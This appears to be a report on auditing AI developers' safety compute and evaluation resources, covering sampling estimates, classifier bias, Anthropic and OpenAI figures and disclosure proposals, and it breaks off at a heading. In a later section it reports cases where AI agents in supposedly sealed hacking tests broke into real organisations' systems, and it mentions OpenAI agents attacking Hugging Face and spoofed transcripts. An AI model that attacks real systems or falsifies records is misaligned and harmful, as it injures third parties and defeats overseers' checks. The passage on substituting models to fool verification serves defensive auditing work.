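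A developer could, for example, remove the middle third of a run and present the checkpoints on either side as neighbours. Only the segment that bridges the gap would fail. If the run had 10,000 segments, an auditor who tested 29 at random would have a 0.3% chance of including it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that tests that need little compute, run on every segment, are a better defence against such fakes. An auditor could check how far the weights moved in each segment, and one that replaced months of training would probably stand out. The auditor should also confirm that the first checkpoint contains random starting weights, because otherwise the developer could have omitted any amount of earlier training.

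Catching a run that the developer never listed requires evidence from the chips. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which chips would log their own activity, inspectors would read the logs, and regulators would track who owned the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which each chip occasionally saves a signed snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. An auditor could ask the developer for a training record that explains every snapshot, and a snapshot that fits no declared run would point to an undeclared one. The report estimated that such logging was one to five years away, and the logging would have to be running before the training began.

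## Estimating how much compute went to safety when jobs are unlabelled

An auditor who has worked out how much compute every large training run used may still not know how much went to safety. Safety work can consist of thousands of small jobs, and often nobody recorded what they were for. Suppose a developer used 100 million GPU-hours in one quarter. Staff labelled 70 million of those hours, including 4 million as safety work, and left the other 30 million unlabelled.

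### What follows without assumptions

If none of the unlabelled hours went to safety, safety took 4% of the total. If all 30 million of them did, it took (4 + 30) / 100 = 34%. The true share must lie between those figures as long as the labels are right and the 100 million hours include all the compute used. The auditor reports this range instead of guessing how the unlabelled hours were used, an approach economists call partial identification.

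A range this wide still rules out some claims. The developer can't have spent 40% of its compute on safety, and a critic who puts the share at 2% is also wrong. But claims of 5% and 20% are both compatible with the records.

If the unlabelled hours have the same mix as the labelled ones, the safety share is 4 / 70, or 5.7%. The true share could be lower, because a safety team that has to justify its budget may label its jobs carefully, leaving few safety hours in the unlabelled pool. It could also be higher, because the team may run many short tests without labelling them.

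Partial evidence is more useful than this assumption. For example, if one account used 18 million of the unlabelled hours only to train a base model, those hours were not safety work, and the upper limit falls from 34% to 16%. An auditor should look for large blocks like this before examining individual jobs.

### Sampling the unlabelled hours

To narrow the range further, the auditor can investigate a random sample. Suppose the auditor draws 400 samples from the full 30 million unlabelled hours, and 20 prove to be safety work. That is 5% of the sample, so about 1.5 million of the unlabelled hours went to safety. With L for the labelled safety hours, U for the unlabelled hours, T for the total and k safety findings in n samples, the estimate is

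safety share = (L + U × k/n) / T = (4 + 30 × 20/400) / 100 = 5.5%

The usual 95% margin for the sampled share is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Over 30 million hours, that is about 0.64 million, so the safety share of the total is between roughly 4.9% and 6.1%. The 400 investigations have narrowed the range from 30 percentage points to about 1.2.

The calculation works only if a job's chance of selection is proportional to its GPU-hours. The auditor can list the unlabelled jobs with a running total of their GPU-hours, pick 400 random numbers between zero and 30 million, and investigate the job where the running total first reaches each number. Financial auditors sample invoices in much the same way, so they are more likely to check a large invoice than a small one.

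Giving every job the same chance of being sampled can produce a badly wrong estimate. For example, the 30 million hours might consist of 9,000 jobs of 500 hours each and 1,000 jobs of 25,500 hours each, with 3,000 of the small jobs being safety work. Safety would then account for 30% of these jobs but only 5% of their hours. An auditor who sampled jobs equally and applied the 30% to the hours would put the developer's safety share at 13%.

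Larger samples give diminishing returns, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many investigations. A sample with no safety work in it also doesn't prove that there was none. If none of the 400 had been safety work, up to about 0.75% of the unlabelled hours could still have been, at 95% confidence.

Jobs that nobody can explain are often a bigger problem than sampling error. The engineer may have left, or the code may be gone. If 40 of the 400 samples remain unexplained and 20 are known to be safety work, the safety share of the pool could be from 5% to 15%. The developer's total would then be between 5.5% and 8.5% before any allowance for sampling error. Dropping the unexplained jobs would hide this uncertainty, because they may differ from the rest.

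The auditor should also draw a smaller sample from the labelled jobs and correct for the mistakes it reveals. If 1% of the 66 million hours labelled as other work were really safety work, the safety share would rise by 0.66 percentage points, slightly more than the sampling margin. It helps to have two people classify each sampled job separately. If they often disagree, the definition of safety work is causing more uncertainty than the sample size.

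### When a classifier does the sorting

A developer with hundreds of thousands of jobs will probably use an AI model to classify them from their code, data and descriptions. The classifier can find most of the safety work and still give the wrong total. For example, if safety work truly accounts for 5.5% of GPU-hours, a classifier that catches 90% of those hours and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would estimate the share at about 7.8%.

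| Kind of work | True hours | Hours flagged as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5.5 million | 4.95 million |
| Everything else | 94.5 million | 2.84 million |
| Total | 100 million | 7.79 million |

The developer would report 7.8%, about two-fifths more than the true share. More compute is wrongly counted as safety work than is wrongly left out, because far more compute goes to other work.

An auditor who knows both error rates can correct the result. If *s* is the share of safety work that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other work that it wrongly flags, then

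true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f) = (0.078 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 5.5%

Epidemiologists use the same formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 2% instead of 3%, the same reported share of 7.8% would imply a true safety share of 6.6%, and at 4% it would imply 4.4%. Measuring the rate on 400 jobs known not to be safety work would give 3% with a margin of about 1.7 points. That would put the corrected share anywhere from 3.7% to 7.3%, a wider range than sampling the unlabelled hours directly gives. Matching the direct sample's precision would take more than 3,000 test jobs. The error rates can also change when staff start describing their jobs differently, so last year's test may not apply.

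It is better to use the classifier to guide sampling. The auditor can run it on the 30 million unlabelled hours, then take 100 samples from the hours it flagged and 300 from the rest. Humans decide what each sampled job was, so the estimate does not depend on the classifier's error rates. In this example, the expected margin of error would be about half that of a plain sample of 400. This improvement is uncertain because only one or two of the 300 samples would be safety work, and one more or fewer would noticeably change the result.

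### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

In September 2026, Anthropic published one of the few real figures for safety compute. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. The share was about 12% for research led by AI, meaning work that Anthropic's model Claude can mostly complete from a general instruction. Anthropic says it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

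The method was to classify that week's research compute by purpose. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists what counted as safety: alignment (getting models to behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation. Evaluation needs a precise definition, since developers also run evaluations to measure how well a model writes code.

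Anthropic called its estimates conservative because, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If such work used 5% of research compute, for example, counting it as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%. But work that mainly serves safety and also improves the product may count entirely as safety, so the true share could be below 6%.

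According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. This is reasonable, but it doesn't make the 6% an underestimate of compute. Safety work could receive a low share of compute and a higher share of effort, which an auditor would have to check against records of staff time.

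The press has interpreted the 12% in incompatible ways. Soni, Infobae and Business Today treat it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* treats it as AI-led research's share of all research compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* says that between 6% and 12% of the company's "computing resources" goes to "safety monitoring". However, the figures are shares of research compute, not of all compute, and they cover a range of safety research rather than monitoring alone.

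On the interpretation that most accounts share, AI-led research cannot have taken more than about half of all research compute. If it is part of the research total and 12% of it was safety work, a larger share would push its safety work alone above the 6% of research compute that went to safety overall. If AI-led research took 30%, safety work would make up about 3.4% of the remaining research compute. The gap between 12% and 3.4% could mean that Anthropic's safety researchers rely more on AI agents than their colleagues do, or that the largest training runs counted as human-led and took up most of the remaining compute.

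The share of compute used for safety can be misleading when measured over a single week. Suppose a developer uses 6 of its 100 units of compute for safety and 40 for one large training run. If the run pauses for a week, the safety share of the compute in use rises from 6% to 10% without any increase in safety work. A figure for a quarter, or a series of weekly figures, would be much less sensitive to the training schedule.

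The safety share also depends on whether it is measured against research compute or all compute. Tom's Hardware's estimate of Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 implies that training, research and internal use took about two-thirds of its compute spending. If the July week was typical and safety jobs ran on equally expensive chips, 6% of research compute was about 4% of all compute, or about $360 million over the half-year.

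Outsiders can do rough calculations like these, but they can't check the 6% itself without the job log, the written rule for classifying jobs and a sample of jobs to which Anthropic applied it. The company's published accounts don't separate safety from other research. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor measures such as these. If the evaluators can see the job log, they could draw their own sample, which would give much stronger evidence than reviewing the company's method. The public would still have to rely on their conclusion if Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, as it did in METR's October review.

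### Verified disclosures, step by step

Two months after Anthropic's post, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published a plan for checking such figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that developers should regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors should verify the reports, to make it possible to slow AI development. Nearly any limit on development could fail if a developer broke it on unmonitored chips, so Lifland considers an account of all the chips necessary even for rules that don't mention compute, such as a required delay before staff may use a new model. A week later, Dean and Larsen set out how the disclosures could work.

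The estimate starts with a log of every job and the GPU-hours it used. The other details required depend on whether the job is research, service to customers, use of models inside the company, or monitoring. For monitoring, the log also lists the jobs being watched. For service to customers, it records the model, the number of tokens, and whether the exchange is later used in training. It also includes the text of the exchange, unless the customer has arranged for the company to keep no data. Auditors would have less evidence of what jobs were for when customers have that arrangement.

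The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, and the conversion can change safety's share considerably. Suppose safety teams used 10 million hours on H100s while other teams used 30 million hours on a newer chip. Without conversion, safety's share is 25%. If the company counts one hour on the newer chip as 2.5 H100-hours, the share falls to 11.8%, and at four H100-hours it falls to 7.7%. The right ratio depends on the kind of job, because a new chip may speed up some calculations much more than others. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they used, which would let readers repeat the calculation with different ones.

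Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers divide the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Capabilities work means anything that makes models more capable to any degree, even if it also makes them safer. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule for ties, so Dean and Larsen's definition could give a lower safety share for the same job log.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend strict definitions. They want a limit on capabilities compute to slow progress even if companies redescribe their work to avoid it, and they want experts to agree on most cases. Counting all of a company's work as capabilities would achieve both but leave the company no room to shift compute to safety research or to customers. They therefore exclude some work, but they consider it much worse to miss capabilities work than to count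 harmless work as capabilities. They think misclassifying a job hardly matters if it uses little compute.

This suits a limit on capabilities research, because mistakes make the limit tighter. But it tends to underestimate safety compute, which also makes companies harder to compare. If two companies did the same amount of safety research, the one whose research more often improved its products would appear to do less.

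The last part of the internal estimate is idle compute, which needs close scrutiny. In a fleet equivalent to one million H100s, 7% idle time over two weeks is about 23.5 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, those hours could provide about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If a company calculates idle time by subtracting logged jobs from total capacity, any job missing from the log will appear as idle time. Power readings can test the idle-time estimate.

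Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company that is not trying to slow down.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

This disclosure supports several figures for the share of compute that went to safety. Non-capabilities research took 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute, which is close to Anthropic's real figure. Adding the misuse filters brings safety to 8% of all compute, or 8.6% of the compute in use. Publishing the whole table prevents a company from reporting only the most flattering of these accurate figures.

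The company would publish such a disclosure regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen want it to appear where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial disclosures or regulation with real penalties. They expect this to encourage internal checks too, because executives and directors would want to be sure of figures they could be liable for.

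Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of non-capabilities projects, for example 30, chosen in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the misclassified share were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Drawing a new sample every two weeks would catch small errors that persist, if readers can recognise a misclassified project from its description. The sample can't reveal safety work that the company put in the capabilities category, or work that it never logged.

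According to Lifland, the outside auditor then has to verify that the visible compute is allocated as claimed and that no compute is hidden. Sampling can check only the allocation. To check for hidden compute, the auditor needs control totals such as chip purchases, leases and power use. Lifland considers publication desirable but less important than verification, so a government could receive the audited figures even if the public did not.

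### How much error remains

Dean and Larsen don't think these basic steps could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit the gaps. Companies could leave out compute, including work done on another company's chips, or report real jobs in the wrong category or with the wrong weight. Dean and Larsen also warn that a figure can become misleading without anyone lying, if teams gradually adapt their work to fit the favourable category. Legal penalties wouldn't rule out deliberate deception by executives, or by staff acting without their knowledge.

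Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure of this kind. That figure assumes that companies adopt those measures on top of the basic steps, and that the auditor knows about nearly all the chips and can tell what a sampled job was for. It is a projection for a system that companies have yet to build, rather than a margin of error from an actual sample. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

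A 6% error could mean six percentage points of all compute or 6% of each figure. The proposed plan would cut the capabilities share in the example from 66%, which includes the customer service that feeds training, to 20%. An error of six percentage points would leave no doubt that a cut of that size had happened, but it would make the 4% for non-capabilities research almost meaningless, because the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. If the error is instead 6% of each figure, the 4% would be accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. The audit is meant to enforce a limit on capabilities research, so readers interested in safety compute should not assume the smaller error.

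### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

Auditors can verify a share of compute only if someone has defined it. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the work of the team that was promised the compute. They agreed that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from a budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. One source recalled that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the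 fourth.

The three schedules lead to very different obligations. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 million GPU-hours a year.

| Meaning of the pledge | Due in the first year | Due over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 20 million | 80 million |
| 5% in each year | 5 million | 20 million |
| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 million | 20 million |

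A later New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1% to 2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is a share of the same 100 million hours, OpenAI fell far short of the first two schedules in the table but met the third. If OpenAI had promised to deliver most of the compute in 2027, nobody could have shown in May 2024 that it had broken that promise.

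The numerator was just as unclear. The announcement presented the compute as part of the new team's work, and the team's members understood it that way. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was still keeping the commitment. If only the team's compute counts, the pledge failed when OpenAI disbanded the team, whatever the schedule. If all safety work counts, an auditor would need a definition of safety work and a company-wide log of jobs. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests might then count, although it is very different from the research OpenAI had announced.

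The words "secured to date" fix the denominator at its July 2023 level, but it is unclear whether that included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. As a company grows, a promise based on a fixed denominator also becomes a smaller share of its total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 alone, so a promise of 20% of the compute it had at the start of that year would have been about 4.4% of what it had at the end.

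The evidence that the team lacked compute is fairly strong. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But this evidence covers only what one team received, and without agreed terms we cannot tell from it whether the company kept its pledge.

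An auditor could check, for example, a commitment to use at least 5 million H100-equivalent hours on a published list of research topics in every quarter until June 2027. The commitment would also specify whether reserved but unused hours count, since a team may be allocated more hours than it has the staff to use. An absolute number of hours removes the dispute over the denominator, and a quarterly minimum prevents the company from postponing everything to the last year.

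### Proposals for a fixed safety share

The idea of reserving compute for safety has returned in stricter forms. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's September post discussed it as one possible way to influence the pace of development, along with limiting the compute available to AI research agents. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require developers to use a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, to serve customers and another, such as 25%, for what it calls transparent safety work. With those shares, at most 5% would be left for everything else, including training more capable models.

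For Anthropic, 25% of all compute would be about six times the rough 4% implied by its July figure. A requirement that large would change how staff label their work. An engineer now gains little by calling a job safety research, but under a minimum share, every borderline job labelled that way would help the company comply. Past error rates for labels or classifiers would no longer be reliable, so the auditor would have to measure them again after the rule took effect.

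Proving compliance would also take many more samples than the 5.5% estimate did. If an auditor sampled 400 GPU-hours from a whole fleet in which a quarter of the work was safety research, the margin of error would be about 4.2 percentage points. A developer with a true share of 27% might comply and still be unable to prove it. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 7,200 samples, unless reliable labels let the auditor concentrate on the doubtful jobs.

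Requiring developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety could also reward waste. A company could meet the requirement by repeating large experiments that teach its researchers little, while a small team's valuable work would barely count if it used few chips. A regulator that adopts such a rule would therefore need to review what the sampled projects produced as well as how many chip-hours they used. Chip-hours alone are easier to audit, but they would show only how much compute went to safety work.

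## Reconstructing what went into a safety evaluation

A developer may know what share of its compute went to safety but not how much went into a particular evaluation. A single evaluation is usually too small to find in the totals for a whole cluster, so an auditor has to add up the compute recorded for individual runs.

### What counts as one evaluation

For accounting purposes, an evaluation is a stated set of tasks that evaluators run on one version of a model, with one set-up, between two dates. A full account of it covers:

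- the model version, including any safeguards that were switched on
- the tasks
- the number of attempts at each task, including those that crashed
- the prompts and tools, such as a web browser or a machine on which the model can run code
- the grading, by people, by software or by another model
- the preparation, from writing the tasks to trying out set-ups

An auditor should take particular care to identify which version of the model was tested. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, notes that one model may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. If evaluators run the same tasks with and without safeguards, an auditor should count two evaluations and treat the work of writing the tasks as shared between them.

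### Counting the tokens

At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, the basic estimate is

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt

An evaluation with 500 tasks, 10 attempts at each and 2 million tokens per attempt would use 10 billion tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the compute is 2 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.002% of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. This would be a big evaluation by most standards. By comparison, agents at Anthropic used about six billion output tokens to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

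The share is larger in chip-hours because chips run at lower utilisation when generating text than when training. The evaluation takes about 11,000 H100-hours at 5% utilisation, and the training run takes about 70 million at 40%, so the evaluation comes to 0.016% of the run. The hypothetical developer with 10,000 H100s could finish the evaluation in a little over an hour using every chip. A 2% error in that developer's control total of 21.6 million GPU-hours would be nearly 40 times the size of the evaluation.

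The scheduler log may not show how much compute a safety evaluation used. Evaluators often send their questions to a model server that runs for weeks and serves many teams at once. The scheduler records the server as one long job, and only the server's own request log can separate the evaluators' tokens from everyone else's.

### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission for long tasks is often attention. When a model is only running, attention adds roughly

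4 × layers × attention heads × size of each head × tokens already in the text

for every token. Suppose each attempt consists of ten sessions of 200,000 tokens, so that an average token has 100,000 others before it. In a model with 80 layers, whose heads in each layer have a combined size of 10,000, attention adds 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The parameters account for only 2 × 10^11. The evaluation's total would then be 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^21. With texts of 1,000 tokens, the addition would be under 2%. Some models compare each token with only part of the earlier text, which lowers the figure.

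A count such as "2 million tokens" can also represent different amounts of computation. An AI agent calls the model again after each action, and each call includes the history so far. Servers usually store the intermediate results from processing that history so that the model doesn't have to process it again. If a session has 40 calls and each adds 5,000 tokens, the model processes 200,000 tokens with this storage and 4.1 million without it, about 20 times as many. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a token count includes the repeated history, and how much of that history the server avoided reprocessing.

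If another model as large as the tested one grades the transcripts, reading each transcript once would add about another 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model before the test to find out what a determined attacker could make it do. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, fine-tuning on a billion tokens would add 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The formula also omits the work of ordinary processors that run the agent's tools and the time AI chips spend waiting for those tools to finish.

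These additions can multiply the first estimate several times over. This matters a great deal when comparing two evaluations, but little when comparing an evaluation with training, since even a tenfold increase would bring the evaluation to only 0.02% of the training run.

### What an auditor can recover later

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Tasks, attempts, tools used, text produced | Crashed attempts, reasoning that nobody stored |
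| Token counts | Text read and generated | Whether the server reused earlier results |
| Interface billing | Tokens and dates for an account | Which test used them; internal use that nobody billed |
| Checkpoint identifiers | Which version the evaluators requested | Whether that version answered |
| Access dates | When evaluators could use the model | How much they used it |

Published reports can supply some details of how an evaluation was set up. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' disclosures, lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, for some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, results over five attempts. An outsider who knows the number of tasks in those weapons tests could at least estimate the total number of attempts.

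Whether transcripts exist often depends on a logging setting. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models, does not log requests unless the customer turns logging on, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The EU code also bars developers from storing or analysing outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. For outside evaluations, the auditor should therefore ask the evaluator for transcripts and the developer for token counts, which seem to fall outside the ban.

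Three kinds of work usually leave too little evidence to measure. Evaluators try prompts and tools that don't work, then delete them. They rerun a batch after a fault and save only the second result. An expert may read 20 transcripts and tell a colleague that the grading looks wrong without writing anything down. Deleted trials and reruns can use a lot of compute. If a team tried four other set-ups on a tenth of the tasks each, it used 40% more compute than the final run alone.

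Billing records can put an upper limit on the usage missing from the transcripts. If the account used 13 billion tokens during the test period and the transcripts contain 10 billion, counted in the same way, abandoned set-ups and reruns used at most 3 billion on that account. The same comparison helps to expose false transcripts. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in its investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face were spoofed.

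### Anthropic's search through 141,006 runs

That attack led to the largest published search of old evaluation records. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By the second day, the company had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

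In all three, Claude was attempting a hacking exercise in an environment from Irregular, an outside testing company. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July.

The search was possible because Anthropic generally stores "traces" of benchmark evaluations. The transcripts contained Claude's actions and written reasoning, so investigators could follow each attack step by step months later.

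Anthropic's July figure of 141,006 was exact, but it was based on an incomplete list. In a September follow-up, the company disclosed that its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* remarks that almost no other developer could search on this scale.

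Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the search works. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that misses a fifth would find them about 41% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find because investigators already knew what they looked like. An auditor could test the search better by hiding a few dozen artificial incidents among the transcripts.

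Some questions remained open even with full transcripts. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training for the biased reasoning in one of the models. It also withdrew its July claim that Claude's written statements were good evidence that Claude believed the targets were simulated. It has since given METR at least eight weeks to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

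The July report counts runs, not tokens or chip-hours, and runs vary too much in length for their number to show how much compute they used. The seven runs in the four incidents each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. If all 141,006 runs had used 2 million tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters, they would have taken about 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the simple formula. Anthropic could presumably replace this illustrative estimate with a real count from the stored transcripts.

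### Receipts for each run

It would be easier to keep the necessary details from the start. A commentary in SC Media asks what happens if an evaluator discovers, three months after a test, that its software was wrongly configured. Logs may have expired by then, and the people who ran the test may not be the ones who maintain the software. The commentary proposes a dated receipt for every run, with these details:

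- the version of the test environment
- the network access that actually applied
- the intended targets
- the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the environment
- where the evaluator stored the evidence

It also proposes two contract terms. The evaluator would have to notify every customer whose runs passed through a faulty system, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. Customers could also require the evaluator to check their past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. Irregular's case supports both ideas, since the company traced its customers' separate disclosures to one problem in a single test scenario.

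These receipts are meant for security incidents, so they would need a few more fields to support resource accounting. The most useful would be the numbers of tokens read, generated and reused, the compute used for grading, and whether the run finished. The software should also number each receipt when the run starts, before anyone knows the result. An auditor who received numbers 1 to 480 and 483 to 500 would know to ask about runs 481 and 482.

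Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider's signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. An outside evaluator can correctly record which model it requested while the provider sends the questions to a smaller model or allows less reasoning than agreed. If the provider substitutes a smaller model, the token formula would use the wrong number of parameters and the results would describe the wrong model.

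### Proving which model answered

*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a workshop on AI verification were strongly interested in proving which version of a model is running. Such proof would show, for instance, whether the model on sale is the one that outsiders tested.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced an answer. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that a model with those weights produced it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

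The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load. FlashProve is still a large improvement, since it would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens, while Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens from the same model.

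At 110 tokens a second, proving the worked example's 10 billion tokens would take about 25,000 H100-hours for a model the size of Maverick. If the time grows in proportion to active parameters, the example's larger model would take around 150,000 H100-hours, more than ten times what the evaluation itself used. An auditor can check a random sample instead. If 5% of the answers came from another model, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, and proving 59 requests of 1,024 tokens each takes about nine minutes on one H100.

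Auditors can't yet use FlashProve to check most safety evaluations. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while an agent's attempt at a task may run to millions. It also requires integer arithmetic and always picks the model's most likely next token, whereas ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's version of the model at every token. An auditor therefore can't use the strict check, which requires every token to match, on past transcripts. A looser check accepts some differences, but it doesn't establish how the text was produced. The auditor also needs to get the model's fingerprint from someone other than the provider being audited.

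Song's alternative records what an ordinary server does and later proves a random sample of the calculations. Its default settings would let a provider skip just under half of the computation on every answer without detection. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the work required for a leading model is uncertain.

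Both systems can show which model wrote an answer, but not how much compute the evaluation used. A developer could run a test ten times, delete all but the most favorable results, and supply valid proofs for those. Numbered receipts and billing totals would protect against this better.

### What the EU code requires

The EU code is unusual in setting expectations for the resources behind an evaluation. Developers who sign it promise evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. It also requires "adequate" compute budgets, staffing and engineering support, but gives no figures for these.

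An auditor can check the 20 days against access dates, but those days may be split between model versions. For example, a team might have had an early checkpoint for 18 days and the release candidate for two. The code's wording leaves room to argue that this is enough, so the account should list the days for each version separately. It should also record hours of work separately from days of access, since one part-time evaluator and a team of ten can both take 20 days.

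For compute, the code mentions sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and reruns. In the worked example, a budget with room for one complete rerun would be 20 billion tokens. The transcripts can show whether the budget was too tight. However large the total, it was probably too tight if a third of the attempts stopped at the token limit while the model was still making progress.

Outside evaluators must also receive adequate resources, but a developer may accept the evaluators' word that they have enough staff, and so may have no record of their hours. Signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It is less clear whether this requirement covers every transcript or failed set-up.

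### Expensive tests and good tests

The code treats the quality of an evaluation separately from its resources. A team with a generous budget can still fail all three quality criteria, which are that the results are sound within the test, that they are a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and that other people could reproduce them.

Suppose one team runs the full evaluation, using 10 billion tokens, but a fault prevents the model's code from running. The model solves 2% of the tasks, and the team reports that the model is not dangerous. Another team runs 50 of the same tasks three times each, using 300 million tokens. Its engineers read the first transcripts, fix the fault and find that the model solves 40%. The second evaluation gave a much better answer with 3% of the compute.

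Two evaluations can also use the same compute and differ in precision. In the extreme case, a model either always solves a given task or never does, so nine of the ten attempts at each task add no information. With 500 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. Spending the same 10 billion tokens on single attempts at 5,000 different tasks would cut it to 1.4 points. If the model's success varies from one attempt to the next, repeated attempts are more useful, particularly for judging whether an attacker with many tries would eventually succeed.

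## Reconstructing staff time from payroll, work traces and recall

Under the EU code, developers should give evaluation teams enough staff, but an auditor cannot tell from token counts whether they did. Timesheets are rare at AI developers, so the auditor has to estimate hours from payroll, traces of work and people's memory.

### Headcount, paid hours, hours worked and contribution

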